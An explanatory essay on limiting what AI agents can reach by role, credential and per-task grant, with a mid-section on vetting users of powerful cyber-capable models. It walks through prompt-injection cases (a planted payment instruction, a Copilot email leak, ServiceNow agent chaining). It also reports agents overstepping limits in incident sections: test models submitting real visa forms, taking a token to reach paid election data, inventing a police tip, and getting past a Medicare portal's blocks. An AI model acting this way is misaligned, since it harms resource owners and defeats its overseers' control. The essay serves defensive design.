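# Role- and credential-based limits on what AI agents can reach

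## What it means to limit an AI agent by role and credential

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, usually on a person's behalf. It can search the web, open files, send messages and change records in a company database, and it decides which of these a request requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such systems as able to decide and act "with limited human supervision" toward complex goals. An organisation that lets an agent onto its network has to decide what the agent may access. Most organisations already do this for employees by role (a nurse may open patient charts) and by credential (a badge, a licence, a security clearance), and the obvious plan is to do the same for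 agents.

"Access" can refer to two decisions, which different people make on different evidence. The first is whether a person may use a powerful AI system at all. The company that sells the system usually decides this, sometimes together with an employer, based on who the person is, whom she works for, and what harm she could do with the system. The second is what the agent may reach once it starts working for her. The owners of the files and services decide this, and they need to consider both the task and the particular file or service the agent would open.

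Permission to use a restricted model doesn't imply permission to reach a particular system. Suppose an AI developer vets a hospital pharmacist and lets her use a model with unusually strong chemistry skills. The vetting gives the hospital no reason to let her agent into the payroll system. Likewise, a payroll clerk may be entitled to see the payroll records without being entitled to use the restricted model.

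Governments have long made this kind of distinction with classified information. Executive Order 13526, the US presidential order on the subject, sets three conditions for seeing a classified item. An agency must find the person eligible (the *clearance*), the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a *need to know*, meaning a duty-related reason to see that item. A clearance alone therefore doesn't give someone access to any particular item. The order also lets agencies waive the need to know for historical researchers and former presidents, under written safeguards, which would make little sense if clearance and need to know were the same test.

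### Dana's order

Dana is a civilian logistics planner at a defence contractor. Her firm ordered 40 hydraulic pumps for a military customer, but the supplier's shipping notice shows 36. She asks an AI assistant to find out why and reconcile the order. Her employer has approved her to use the assistant, which settles the first decision. The computer that runs the assistant has a network path to four things.

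| Resource | What Dana may do there herself | What this task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public supplier site | Read anything | Read the shipping notice |
| The firm's order system | View and edit her team's orders, approve small payments | Read one order, propose a change to one line |
| Restricted military parts database (unclassified, but the law limits who may see it) | Look up parts on her own contract | Perhaps check one part number |
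| Secret deployment plan | Nothing: she holds no clearance | Nothing |

There should be no network path to the deployment plan. But people miswire networks and save files in the wrong folder, so the access rules must also deny access to it. They should deny it even if Dana gets a clearance, because she doesn't need to know where the customer is sending the pumps to count them.

The second row shows the less dramatic mismatch. Dana can approve payments, and the assistant can too if it runs under her login, though it doesn't need that power to reconcile a count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes between an agent's available tools, which show what it can invoke, and authorization, which governs what it is allowed to do.

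In access control, a *resource* is anything an owner wants to protect, such as a file, database, service or device. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program that can hold permissions and be held accountable for using them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much access-control vocabulary, defines the principal as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. Dana is a principal, and the assistant can be one too if the firm gives it its own identity. The firm can then tell from its logs which changes Dana made and which the assistant made for her. Booth and colleagues propose exploring an identity that marks the agent as an agent and a link from that identity to a specific person.

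A *credential* is evidence of identity, role, licence or clearance, or the digital token that stands for it. *Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request. *Authorization* determines whether that requester may take a particular action on a particular resource at that time. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a woman who guards the gate at Company A during the week and works as a shift manager at Company B on weekends. Company B can authenticate her without having to give her authority over its gate, however well Company A trained her for that work.

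*Least privilege* means that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. The third column of the table is an attempt to apply this principle, and most of the trouble with agents comes from the uncertainty marked by "perhaps" in that column.

### From file owners to roles to attributes

The first two formal models of access control came out of US Department of Defense computing in the 1960s and 1970s. In *discretionary* access control, whoever controls a file decides who else may open it. In *mandatory* access control, a central authority sets labels and rules that neither users nor data owners can relax. A hospital using mandatory control might stop psychiatrists from sharing even their own notes with a colleague. NIST's glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)* gives the military example of a data owner who can neither decide who holds a top-secret clearance nor re-mark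 a top-secret file as secret.

Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting information they had no right to. Nobody at the time knew how to build a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

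Least privilege is one of the eight, and they count the military need-to-know rule as an instance of it. They argue that it limits the damage from an accident or error and, when someone misuses a privilege, shortens the list of programs an investigator has to audit.

Another principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to refuse all access unless a rule permits it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit something, the user who is refused complains, and the administrator fixes it. If the system instead permits everything except what the rules forbid, a forgotten rule lets someone in, and in normal use nobody may ever find out. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because the authority behind it may have changed. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held by different people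 or programs, where one key would be too easy to steal or trick out of someone.

In their airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline may trust him and still withhold the print function, so that a police request for the passenger list has to go to the right level of management.

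Early networks mostly implemented these ideas by attaching an access list, a list of approved names, to each object. Hu and colleagues note that owners have to remember to take people off these lists, and that when they forget, users accumulate privileges over the years.

*Role-based* access control attaches permissions to roles, and people or agents get the permissions by holding a role. In a hospital, the doctor's role includes prescribing, the pharmacist's includes dispensing but not prescribing, and the doctor cannot pass the power to prescribe on to a nurse. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) used this example in *Role-Based Access Controls* to argue that discretionary control does not suit all civilian organizations, contrary to the conventional view at the time that mandatory control suited the military and discretionary control suited everyone else. Discretionary control assumes that users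 own the data they handle, but a bank teller or a nurse handles records that belong to the institution, under laws and professional rules that the individual has no authority to waive.

Roles also save labour, because the duties in a role change slowly while staff come and go. An administrator mostly adds new employees to existing roles and removes departing ones. According to NIST, a US standards committee adopted a model developed from the 1992 paper as an industry standard in 2004.

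Roles work poorly when access should depend on more than someone's job. A hospital may want a nurse to see certain records only if she works in the right department, has recent privacy training and is in the building. With roles alone, the administrator has to create a separate role for each combination of conditions, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

*Attribute-based* access control decides each request from facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, a single rule lets nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. The rule also covers a nurse practitioner who joins the department next week, without anyone editing it. On this view, a role or a name on an access list is just another attribute. Hu and colleagues say they do not compare the cost and effectiveness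 of attributes with those of other methods, so their guide is good evidence of what attribute rules can express, but not that organisations run them more safely. The rules also depend on accurate facts. If the personnel system still lists Dana on a contract she left in March, a rule that relies on that record will let her in.

### What changes when the requester is an agent

The 2014 guide already allowed for requesters that are not people, which it calls "non-person entities". It adds that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority to perform it. That still holds for AI agents, but it is harder to know beforehand what they will request.

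In ordinary software, programmers fix the possible paths in code. A script that matches orders to shipments fetches the order and the notice, compares two numbers and prints the difference. Barring a bug or a break-in, it will never fetch a deployment plan, even if an administrator has mistakenly given it access to one. An agent instead gets a goal and picks its steps at run time based on whatever text it has in front of it. For Zhou and Zhang, the central difference is that an agent builds its control flow from language that mixes instructions with outside observations.

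In the pump order example, the supplier's notice might mention a revised schedule from the customer. The assistant searches the files for that schedule and finds the deployment plan, which may well explain why the customer cut its order to 36. The assistant has not malfunctioned or acted maliciously, because the file is relevant to Dana's question. But the search tool ranks files by relevance, which does not show whether anyone has permitted the assistant to read them.

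*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current large language models, the text-trained systems that drive these agents, enforce no security boundary between the instructions in a prompt and the other material in it. A sentence planted on the supplier's site can therefore affect the assistant as if Dana had typed it. This makes prompt injection a new route to the old problem of the confused deputy, a program with legitimate privileges that someone steers into using them for the wrong party.

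Another, less obvious difficulty comes from the role model itself. Ferraiolo and Kuhn attach roles to "transactions", procedures that designers have bound to particular data in advance. In their bank example, a teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor making a correction may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, and differ only in the procedure each one runs. An agent given the teller's raw read and write access, without the teller's procedure, can make corrections as well as deposits. So Dana's role carries over safely to her assistant only where the assistant has to use fixed procedures like "propose a change to this line". Where it can write to the order database directly, the "planner" role restricts it much less than it restricts her.

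Least privilege has a similar problem. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's method is to identify the job, determine the minimum privileges it requires, and restrict the user to those. For an agent, those minimum privileges may not be known yet. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked what happens when an agent combines data from several sources and the result is more sensitive than its parts. Dana may be entitled to see a part number, a quantity and a delivery date, each in its own system, but together they might reveal something about the deployment that she is not entitled to know.

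The choice of plan also matters, because two plans can reach the same goal with very different permissions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to someone new. Dana's assistant could compare the part numbers itself or paste restricted data into a free online converter. Either way the order is reconciled, and Dana could not tell from the result alone which had happened.

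An approval can also become outdated before the change it authorizes is made. If the supplier corrects its notice while the assistant's amendment is queued, the approval Dana gave an hour ago no longer fits the facts, and a check made only at submission will miss this.

All of these affect how wide to make the assistant's *grant*, the authority that someone delegates to it for one task. If the grant covers only the one order and the shipping notice, the assistant may never learn that the supplier has replaced the pump with a newer model under a different number, because only the restricted database records the change. But the assistant can approve a payment that Dana never asked about if its grant covers everything she can open.

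## The failures that access limits are meant to prevent

How much access to give an agent depends on what can go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, names three ways badly designed AI systems open new paths to attackers: excessive system access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. Designers have to consider at least two more failures. Authority can grow as agents hand work to each other, and an agent can get into a system that nobody gave it access to.

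### Access broader than the task

Someone who connects an agent to a system may not know which records it will need, and so may give it standing permission to access all of them. Months may pass without harm, but if the agent makes a mistake or an outsider obtains its credential, the damage can extend to everything the permission covers.

This happened on a large scale in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft, the sales-software firm that owns Drift, lets companies connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many firms keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that gives one application a token for acting inside another, so nobody has to share a password. Anyone who holds the token can use it, much like a hotel key card.

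Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connect Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. Salesloft confirmed this, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said the theft involved no vulnerability in the Salesforce platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). The tokens were valid, so Salesforce returned the records they covered.

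Google estimated that the breach "potentially impacted" over 700 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). This figure is an estimate of exposure, not a count of confirmed victims. The thieves also got into a small number of Google mailboxes that companies had connected through the Drift Email feature, according to *Compromised Salesloft Drift Tokens Enable Data Theft Across Integrations*, an entry in the security vendor Wiz's incident database.

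The attackers bypassed the AI model and used its permissions directly, so better instructions or a better model would not have helped, but narrower tokens would have. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this access Drift needed, but a website chatbot seems unlikely to need to copy customer contact details and support records in bulk, which is what some affected companies believe the thieves were after. A token that could only look up one visitor's account and add one sales lead would have been much less useful to a thief.

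Expiry dates also help, but the attackers had taken *refresh tokens* too, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. If a refresh token lasts indefinitely, a thief can keep obtaining new access tokens even if each one lasts only an hour. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to re-authenticate the connection, which would invalidate the existing tokens. The alert didn't mention the theft, Krebs on Security notes, so customers who took it for routine maintenance had little reason to hurry.

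Running Dana's assistant under her own login would create the same kind of excess.

### The confused deputy

Narrower permissions don't fully solve the confused deputy problem, because the deputy needs the very permission that somebody else misuses.

Norm Hardy, a programmer, named the problem in a short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a machine can run) on a commercial time-sharing system. The operating system let the compiler write to files in a system directory because the compiler kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and allowed it to overwrite the billing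 records.

The customer was not authorized to access the billing file, and the compiler did not need to. The operating system allowed the access because it checked only the compiler's permissions, which covered the file.

Least privilege would have helped a bit. If the operating system had let the compiler write only to the statistics file in that directory, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics file by naming it, because the compiler needed to write to that file. Hardy's remedy was to tie the authority to the request. Instead of a file name, the customer would hand over a *capability*, a reference to a file that carries the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output with the customer's right and statistics with its own, so a customer with no right to the billing file couldn't make the compiler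 overwrite it.

Prompt injection causes the same failure as in the compiler story, with text in place of a file name. Suppose the supplier's shipping page contains an instruction for any order-processing assistant to clear the discrepancy by paying the outstanding invoice. Dana asks her assistant to reconcile the order, and the assistant opens the page, treats the instruction as part of her request and calls the payment tool. The payment system allows the payment because Dana may approve one of this size. The supplier has used text on its own website to get an invoice paid that it had no authority to approve.

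In June 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and files. One crafted email could make the assistant leak internal data to the sender, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so this is evidence that the attack can work, not that anyone used it to steal data. The only permission an attacker would have needed was the ability to send someone an email.

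Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. His compiler received the customer's file name through a specific input, so a programmer could tell which authority went with it. An agent's next step depends on everything it has read, and there may be no way to tell whether a given step came from Dana or from the page. Engineers have developed defences that filter or isolate untrusted text, but a designer who expects them to fail sometimes will also limit what the assistant can do after it reads such text. For example, it might be able to propose a change to the order but not approve a payment. This makes the assistant less useful because it has to come back to Dana more often, and how much of that a firm should accept depends on what the payment tool can do.

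### An agent that exceeds its task unprompted

An agent can also reach something it shouldn't without any outsider involved. If the route its designers intended fails, an agent with a general tool, such as a web browser, may take another route to the same goal. The designers never meant to allow that route, but the browser can reach it, so nothing stops the agent.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several incidents of this kind from its own tests. In some, the model was supposed to practise filling in a government form on a mock site. When the practice form failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model repeatedly went to the real website and submitted the form there, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German news-agency report. In one run the model had been told to fill in the form without submitting it. According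 to Anthropic, the model expected a confirmation page before submission.

The real site in Anthropic's disclosure seems to have been the US State Department's. A department official confirmed that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a piece on the opinion site PJ Media. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic didn't name the agency, so the link between the two accounts is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

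Reports disagree on the dates. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all of them to 2026. If the earlier date is right, most of the applications were in a government system for over a year before anyone told the department what they were.

PJ Media concludes that a program which meets an obstacle can treat a restriction as something to overcome. That doesn't seem quite right for the visa forms. The real site is open to anyone, and the obstacle was a practice page that wouldn't load. The conclusion fits another of Anthropic's cases better. A researcher was using Claude for an internal statistics project, and the model obtained an access token from the state of Georgia's public data dashboard. It then used the token to query election data that the state normally sells.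 Nobody had told it to get around the fee, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms*. (The data were aggregate vote counts, not records of individual voters.)

These two cases need different limits. For the practice form, a list of permitted addresses would have been enough. If the test browser had been able to open only the mock site, the model could not have reached the State Department, whatever it concluded about where the form belonged.

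An address list would help less in the Georgia case, because a statistics project may have a good reason to visit a state's data site. A rule that an agent may use only the credentials its principal has issued to it for the task, and may not collect others, would help more. Georgia could also check whether the token's holder has paid when a query arrives, since the dashboard will issue a token to any visitor and holding one is therefore poor evidence of payment.

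Anthropic has since cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also moved some tests to offline copies of websites and restricted the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says its new blocking tools stopped every case in its report when it tested them. That's a good sign, but known cases are an easy test. The company also concedes that some tasks are hard to train without the internet.

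### Authority that grows as agents pass work along

Suppose Dana's firm has followed the earlier advice, so her assistant can propose a change to an order but cannot pay anyone. The firm also has a finance agent that can make payments. The assistant works out that the order won't close until an invoice is paid, so it asks the finance agent to pay it. The finance agent confirms that the request comes from one of the firm's own agents and pays the invoice.

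Both agents stayed within their permissions, yet Dana's question about four missing pumps led to a payment. The finance agent is a confused deputy, but checking the requester's identity won't catch the problem because the requester is a legitimate program. The check would have to look at what Dana originally asked for, and that information may be gone by the second or third hand-off.

Agents can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. Suppose one agent can read the restricted parts database but can't send anything outside the firm, while another can email suppliers but can't read the database. Each is fairly safe alone, but if they can message each other, the first can pass restricted data to the second, which can email it to suppliers.

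Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni demonstrated the basic problem in November 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to handle internal requests. He placed instructions in a text field that a low-level user could edit. When an agent working for a more senior user read the field, it called on a second, more powerful agent that could read or change records the low-level user had no right to access. The default settings let the agents find and call each other. ServiceNow said this was the intended behaviour and clarified its documentation. As with Copilot, this was a demonstration and not an attack on a real company.

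Passing the original grant along with the work addresses this failure. Each agent in the chain may narrow the grant before passing the work on but may never widen it, and the agent that finally acts needs permission from both its own role and the grant. The finance agent would then refuse a request to pay an invoice if the accompanying grant only permitted reconciling the order.

Applied strictly, though, this rule would make some agents useless. An employee can't open the salary database, but she is entitled to ask the personnel agent for her own payslip, and the agent is useful to her because it can open records that she can't. Somebody has to write an exception for such requests, and the safest form is probably a fixed procedure, such as "return the payslip of the person asking", similar to the transactions in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank example.

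### The Medicare portal

Unlike in the cases described so far, where someone had given an agent too much access, nobody had delegated the access in the Australian Medicare incident of June 2026.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, kept a web portal where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a research question about medical spending. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files.

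*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the portal. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it did so after the portal had refused it certain information. OpenAI described the material as "aggregate health statistics and internal file names" and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its email to the agency said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had also written to the government server, though only to create a small test file.

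The agency learned of this slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
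| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |

The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the government told the public on 24 September. OpenAI took 83 days to send its notice, including about a month after its staff had written up the incident. No law required it to act faster. Renju Jose reported for Reuters, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify.

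The government ordered a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covered reporting duties, information-sharing, the adequacy of existing offences, and ways to strengthen agencies' networks. In November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the report and its findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Another is to explore criminal-law options, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

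Those recommendations mostly concern AI companies' obligations to the government. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had also said that investigators would ask why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The public still doesn't know why those systems failed to detect it.

OpenAI could have prevented the incident by restricting which sites its agent could reach. But Services Australia had no relationship with the agent, which was just another anonymous visitor to its portal. The owner of a public website can't count on strangers to restrain their software, so the portal's own defences are the important ones.

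Albanese said that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it "found a way around those blocks". Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation and fail-safe defaults call for the same refusal on every route to those files. A refusal that covers only the expected route stops only visitors who don't try another. Least privilege also applies to the portal's own software. The part that answers the public needs to read published statistics, and it's hard to see why it should be able to list internal files or create new ones.

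The portal was also old. The minister responsible asked for its data to move to the government's newer and better-protected open-data site, but only after the breach. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* on frontier AI, which was out by late May, had already warned agencies that such systems increase the risk from known vulnerabilities, legacy systems and weak cyber hygiene. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* gives the practical version, which is to replace or isolate legacy systems wherever operations allow. An isolated portal might still have let the agent in, but there would have been less to reach from it. (Albanese said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, so some separation may have worked.)

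The agent may have met better defences at another agency that morning. According to Information Age, the tabled documents show that before it turned to the portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles described the agent's dealings with other Australian sites as "entirely normal", which is consistent with the documents only if he meant what it obtained and not what it attempted. If the documents are right, the same agent on the same task got internal files from one public body and nothing non-public from another because of differences in the resources it tried to reach.

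Services Australia also failed to detect the intrusion, and learned of it from the company whose software had carried it out. The national audit office, ANAO, had earlier rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents "partly effective".

### What access limits do not prevent

The table lists each of these failures with the limit most directly relevant to it. It also includes two cases that ended badly even though everyone had the proper permissions.

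| Failure | Case | Relevant limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access broader than the task | Theft of Drift's tokens, August 2025 | Narrow, expiring tokens, including refresh tokens | A thief can use whatever the narrow token covers until it expires |
| Confused deputy | Hardy's compiler; the Copilot email demonstration | Tie authority to the requester; remove risky powers once the agent has read outside text | Injected text can misuse the powers that remain |
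| Agent exceeds its task unprompted | Visa forms on the real State Department site | A list of permitted sites; no credentials beyond those issued for the task | The agent can misuse a site that is on the list |
| Authority grows between agents | The ServiceNow demonstration | The original grant travels with the work and can only shrink | Someone writes an exception too broadly |
| Agent enters where nobody granted access | Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | The resource's own checks on every route; isolation of old systems | A flaw that the owner hasn't found |
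| Harmful act within granted permissions | False murder tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | None that can judge the content; a person can review it first | The reviewer misses it |
| Bad judgement by an authorised person | Test rules that allowed form-filling on live sites; Dana's hasty approval | None that can supply judgement; narrow roles reduce the damage | Two approvers can make the same mistake |

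The Philadelphia tip came from another Anthropic test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's cheaper models, had to carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although, as Rhein-Zeitung points out, the page didn't contain a description. The police website's filter marked the message as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

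Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or buy things, but not to fill in forms, and the police form was open to anyone. The model therefore had permission from both Anthropic and the police to use it. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but a detective who followed up the tip would still have wasted time on it. An access rule could have blocked the model from using the form or held the message until a person had read it, but it couldn't have distinguished an invented tip from a real one, because both are sent as the same request to the same form.

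Dana's assistant could do something similar with the narrowest permission her firm can grant, which lets it change one line of one order. It could change 40 pumps to 36 without anyone exceeding their authority. But if the other four pumps are on a second truck, nobody will be expecting them.

The people who set up the Philadelphia test were presumably authorized to do so. They considered accounts and purchases but not what a made-up message could do on a live website, and checking their identity or role would not have revealed this oversight. Dana's judgement can fail in a more ordinary way. After her assistant has proposed thirty correct changes in a row, she may approve the next one without opening the shipping notice. Her firm can require a second approval for large orders, though a colleague who trusts Dana may read the notice no more carefully than she did. It can also keep her role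 narrow, so that a careless approval affects only her own team's orders.

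## Deciding who qualifies for a powerful AI system

Before Dana's firm can decide what her assistant may reach, somebody has to decide that she may use the model that runs it. Anyone with a payment card can buy access to most models, but a few are riskier to sell that way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. A hospital's network engineer could use such a model to find and fix flaws in the network, but an extortionist could use it to find the same flaws and lock the hospital out of its patient records.

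Someone who wants to fix flaws in a piece of software and someone who wants to exploit them would both ask the model to look for those flaws, so the developer can learn little from the request. The developer has to decide who gets access based on facts about the person.

### Seven grounds for access

A *ground* for access is a fact about applicants that a scheme accepts as a reason to let them in.

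| Ground | What it is evidence of | Who can withdraw it | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Having money | The developer, by closing the account | A criminal with funds | A public hospital with no budget |
| Invitation | The developer knows the applicant, or knows someone who does | Whoever issued it | A well-connected firm that doesn't need the model | Competent people the developer hasn't heard of |
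| Employer | An organisation has hired the person and can answer for her | The employer, or the developer by dropping the employer | Colleagues whose work has nothing to do with the model | Freelancers and volunteers |
| Job role | A duty that the model would help with | The employer | Someone with an inflated title | Someone who does the work without the title |
| Professional licence | Training, and a board that hears complaints | The licensing board | A licensed person who has turned dishonest | Anyone in an occupation without licences |
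| Security clearance | A government's finding that the person can keep secrets | The government | A cleared person with no relevant duty | Anyone whose job never required a clearance |
| Nationality | A legal tie to a country | Hardly anyone | Criminals at home | Defenders abroad, including allies |

Payment is the easiest of these to check, but it shows the least about what someone will do. An extortionist who collected a ransom last month can outspend a public hospital. Closing his account does little, since he can open another with a different card.

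Invitation is quick, which can make it sensible in an emergency. If a new model finds flaws in software that runs on most of the world's servers, the developer may want the few people who maintain that software to have the model this week, and it probably knows who they are. But the developer can only invite people it has heard of, and outsiders can't tell whether it chose them carefully or as a favour.

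Employer and job role overlap as criteria for access. A contract between a developer and a bank may cover everyone at the bank, from the security team to event planners, unless it also names roles. Naming roles narrows access to people whose duties call for the model. However, employers choose their own job titles, so a new company with two founders could give both of them the title of head of security.

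Someone other than the holder's employer can revoke a professional licence. A pharmacist who misuses a chemistry model can therefore lose the right to practise, while an employee who is dismissed can look for the same job elsewhere. Most countries don't license the people who look for software flaws, so licences are of little use in deciding who qualifies for a model like Mythos.

A security clearance is good evidence that someone can keep secrets, but investigators don't check whether she can secure a network. In the United States, she also can't apply for a clearance by herself, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor her for a job that needs one.

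Nationality is the crudest of the seven. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Taken literally, a rule like that admits an American extortionist and excludes a Canadian who runs an Ohio hospital's network. Nationality has some bearing on whether a foreign government could pressure someone and which courts could try her. But she won't normally lose it by misusing a model, so it gives her no extra reason to behave.

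A scheme can require people to meet several criteria at once, as the rules for classified information do. Each added requirement usually excludes more people who shouldn't have access, but also more who should.

### Why a duty is better than money or connections

Roles and credentials are a good basis for access mainly because of the duties attached to them. The hospital's engineer has a duty to protect its network, which explains both why she needs the model and which uses are proper. Her job includes scanning the hospital's systems, but not a bank's. Being rich or knowing somebody at the developer provides no similar basis for telling proper uses from improper ones.

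The developer can also publish a criterion based on a duty. If the rule is that operators of hospitals and public water systems may apply, an applicant can check whether she meets it, and a journalist can check whether the developer followed it. Neither could easily check a rule that admits "people we know and trust". A price is just as easy to publish, so the only problem with using payment as the criterion is that it is unrelated to what the applicant will do.

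Finally, a credential deters misuse because its holder could lose it. The pharmacist could lose a licence that took years to earn over a single misuse, while someone who bought access risks only an account. This deterrent depends on the licensing board or employer hearing about the misuse, so a developer that closes accounts without telling anyone gives up most of the benefit.

Running these models costs money, and the developer can still charge for access once it has decided who is eligible. It can charge a public hospital less than a bank if it wants both to have the model.

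### Objections to credentials

Critics can fairly object that credentials often measure wealth indirectly. Training takes years and costs money, and large contractors can sponsor security clearances more easily than small ones. A developer that treats "works at a major bank" as a qualification is in effect giving access to the rich and the established.

Eligibility should depend on an applicant's duties, not the employer's prestige. A county water utility's only computer technician has the same kind of duty as a bank's security department. But checking a thousand small utilities takes far more work than checking ten banks, so a developer with a small vetting team will tend to start with the banks and may never get to the utilities. Unless the developer or the government pays for the extra checking, access will still favor prestigious employers in practice, even if the criteria are based on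 duty.

Many independent researchers have no employer or licence. Some find serious flaws in other people's software and report them to the owners. A scheme could accept that record as evidence, since the owners can confirm it. It could also let an established member vouch for a newcomer. Access would then depend partly on connections again, but vouching is safer if the member's own access depends on how the newcomer behaves. A researcher with no record yet could start with permission to test only software on her own machine.

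An insider can meet every requirement and still misuse the model. A credential is evidence about a person's past, so it can't rule out a later bribe or a grudge against a former boss. Requiring credentials does give investigators a much shorter list of suspects, all identified by name. It also deters people who value their careers, but probably not someone who expects to make more from one theft than from the rest of her working life. The limits on what her agent can reach would still apply.

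### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model to a handful of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak, according to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Each company decided for itself who got its most powerful models, and both often included major enterprise customers.

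Participants qualified because the developer invited them. A large customer can be a sensible choice, because big firms run software that millions of people depend on. But the developer also wants to keep its large customers, so an outsider who sees one on the list can't tell which reason mattered. A better check is whether the list includes people who matter for security but buy nothing, such as a volunteer who maintains a program that much of the internet uses.

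### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, partly in response to models like Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process for "covered frontier models".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count, based on a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to select which trusted partners get early access.

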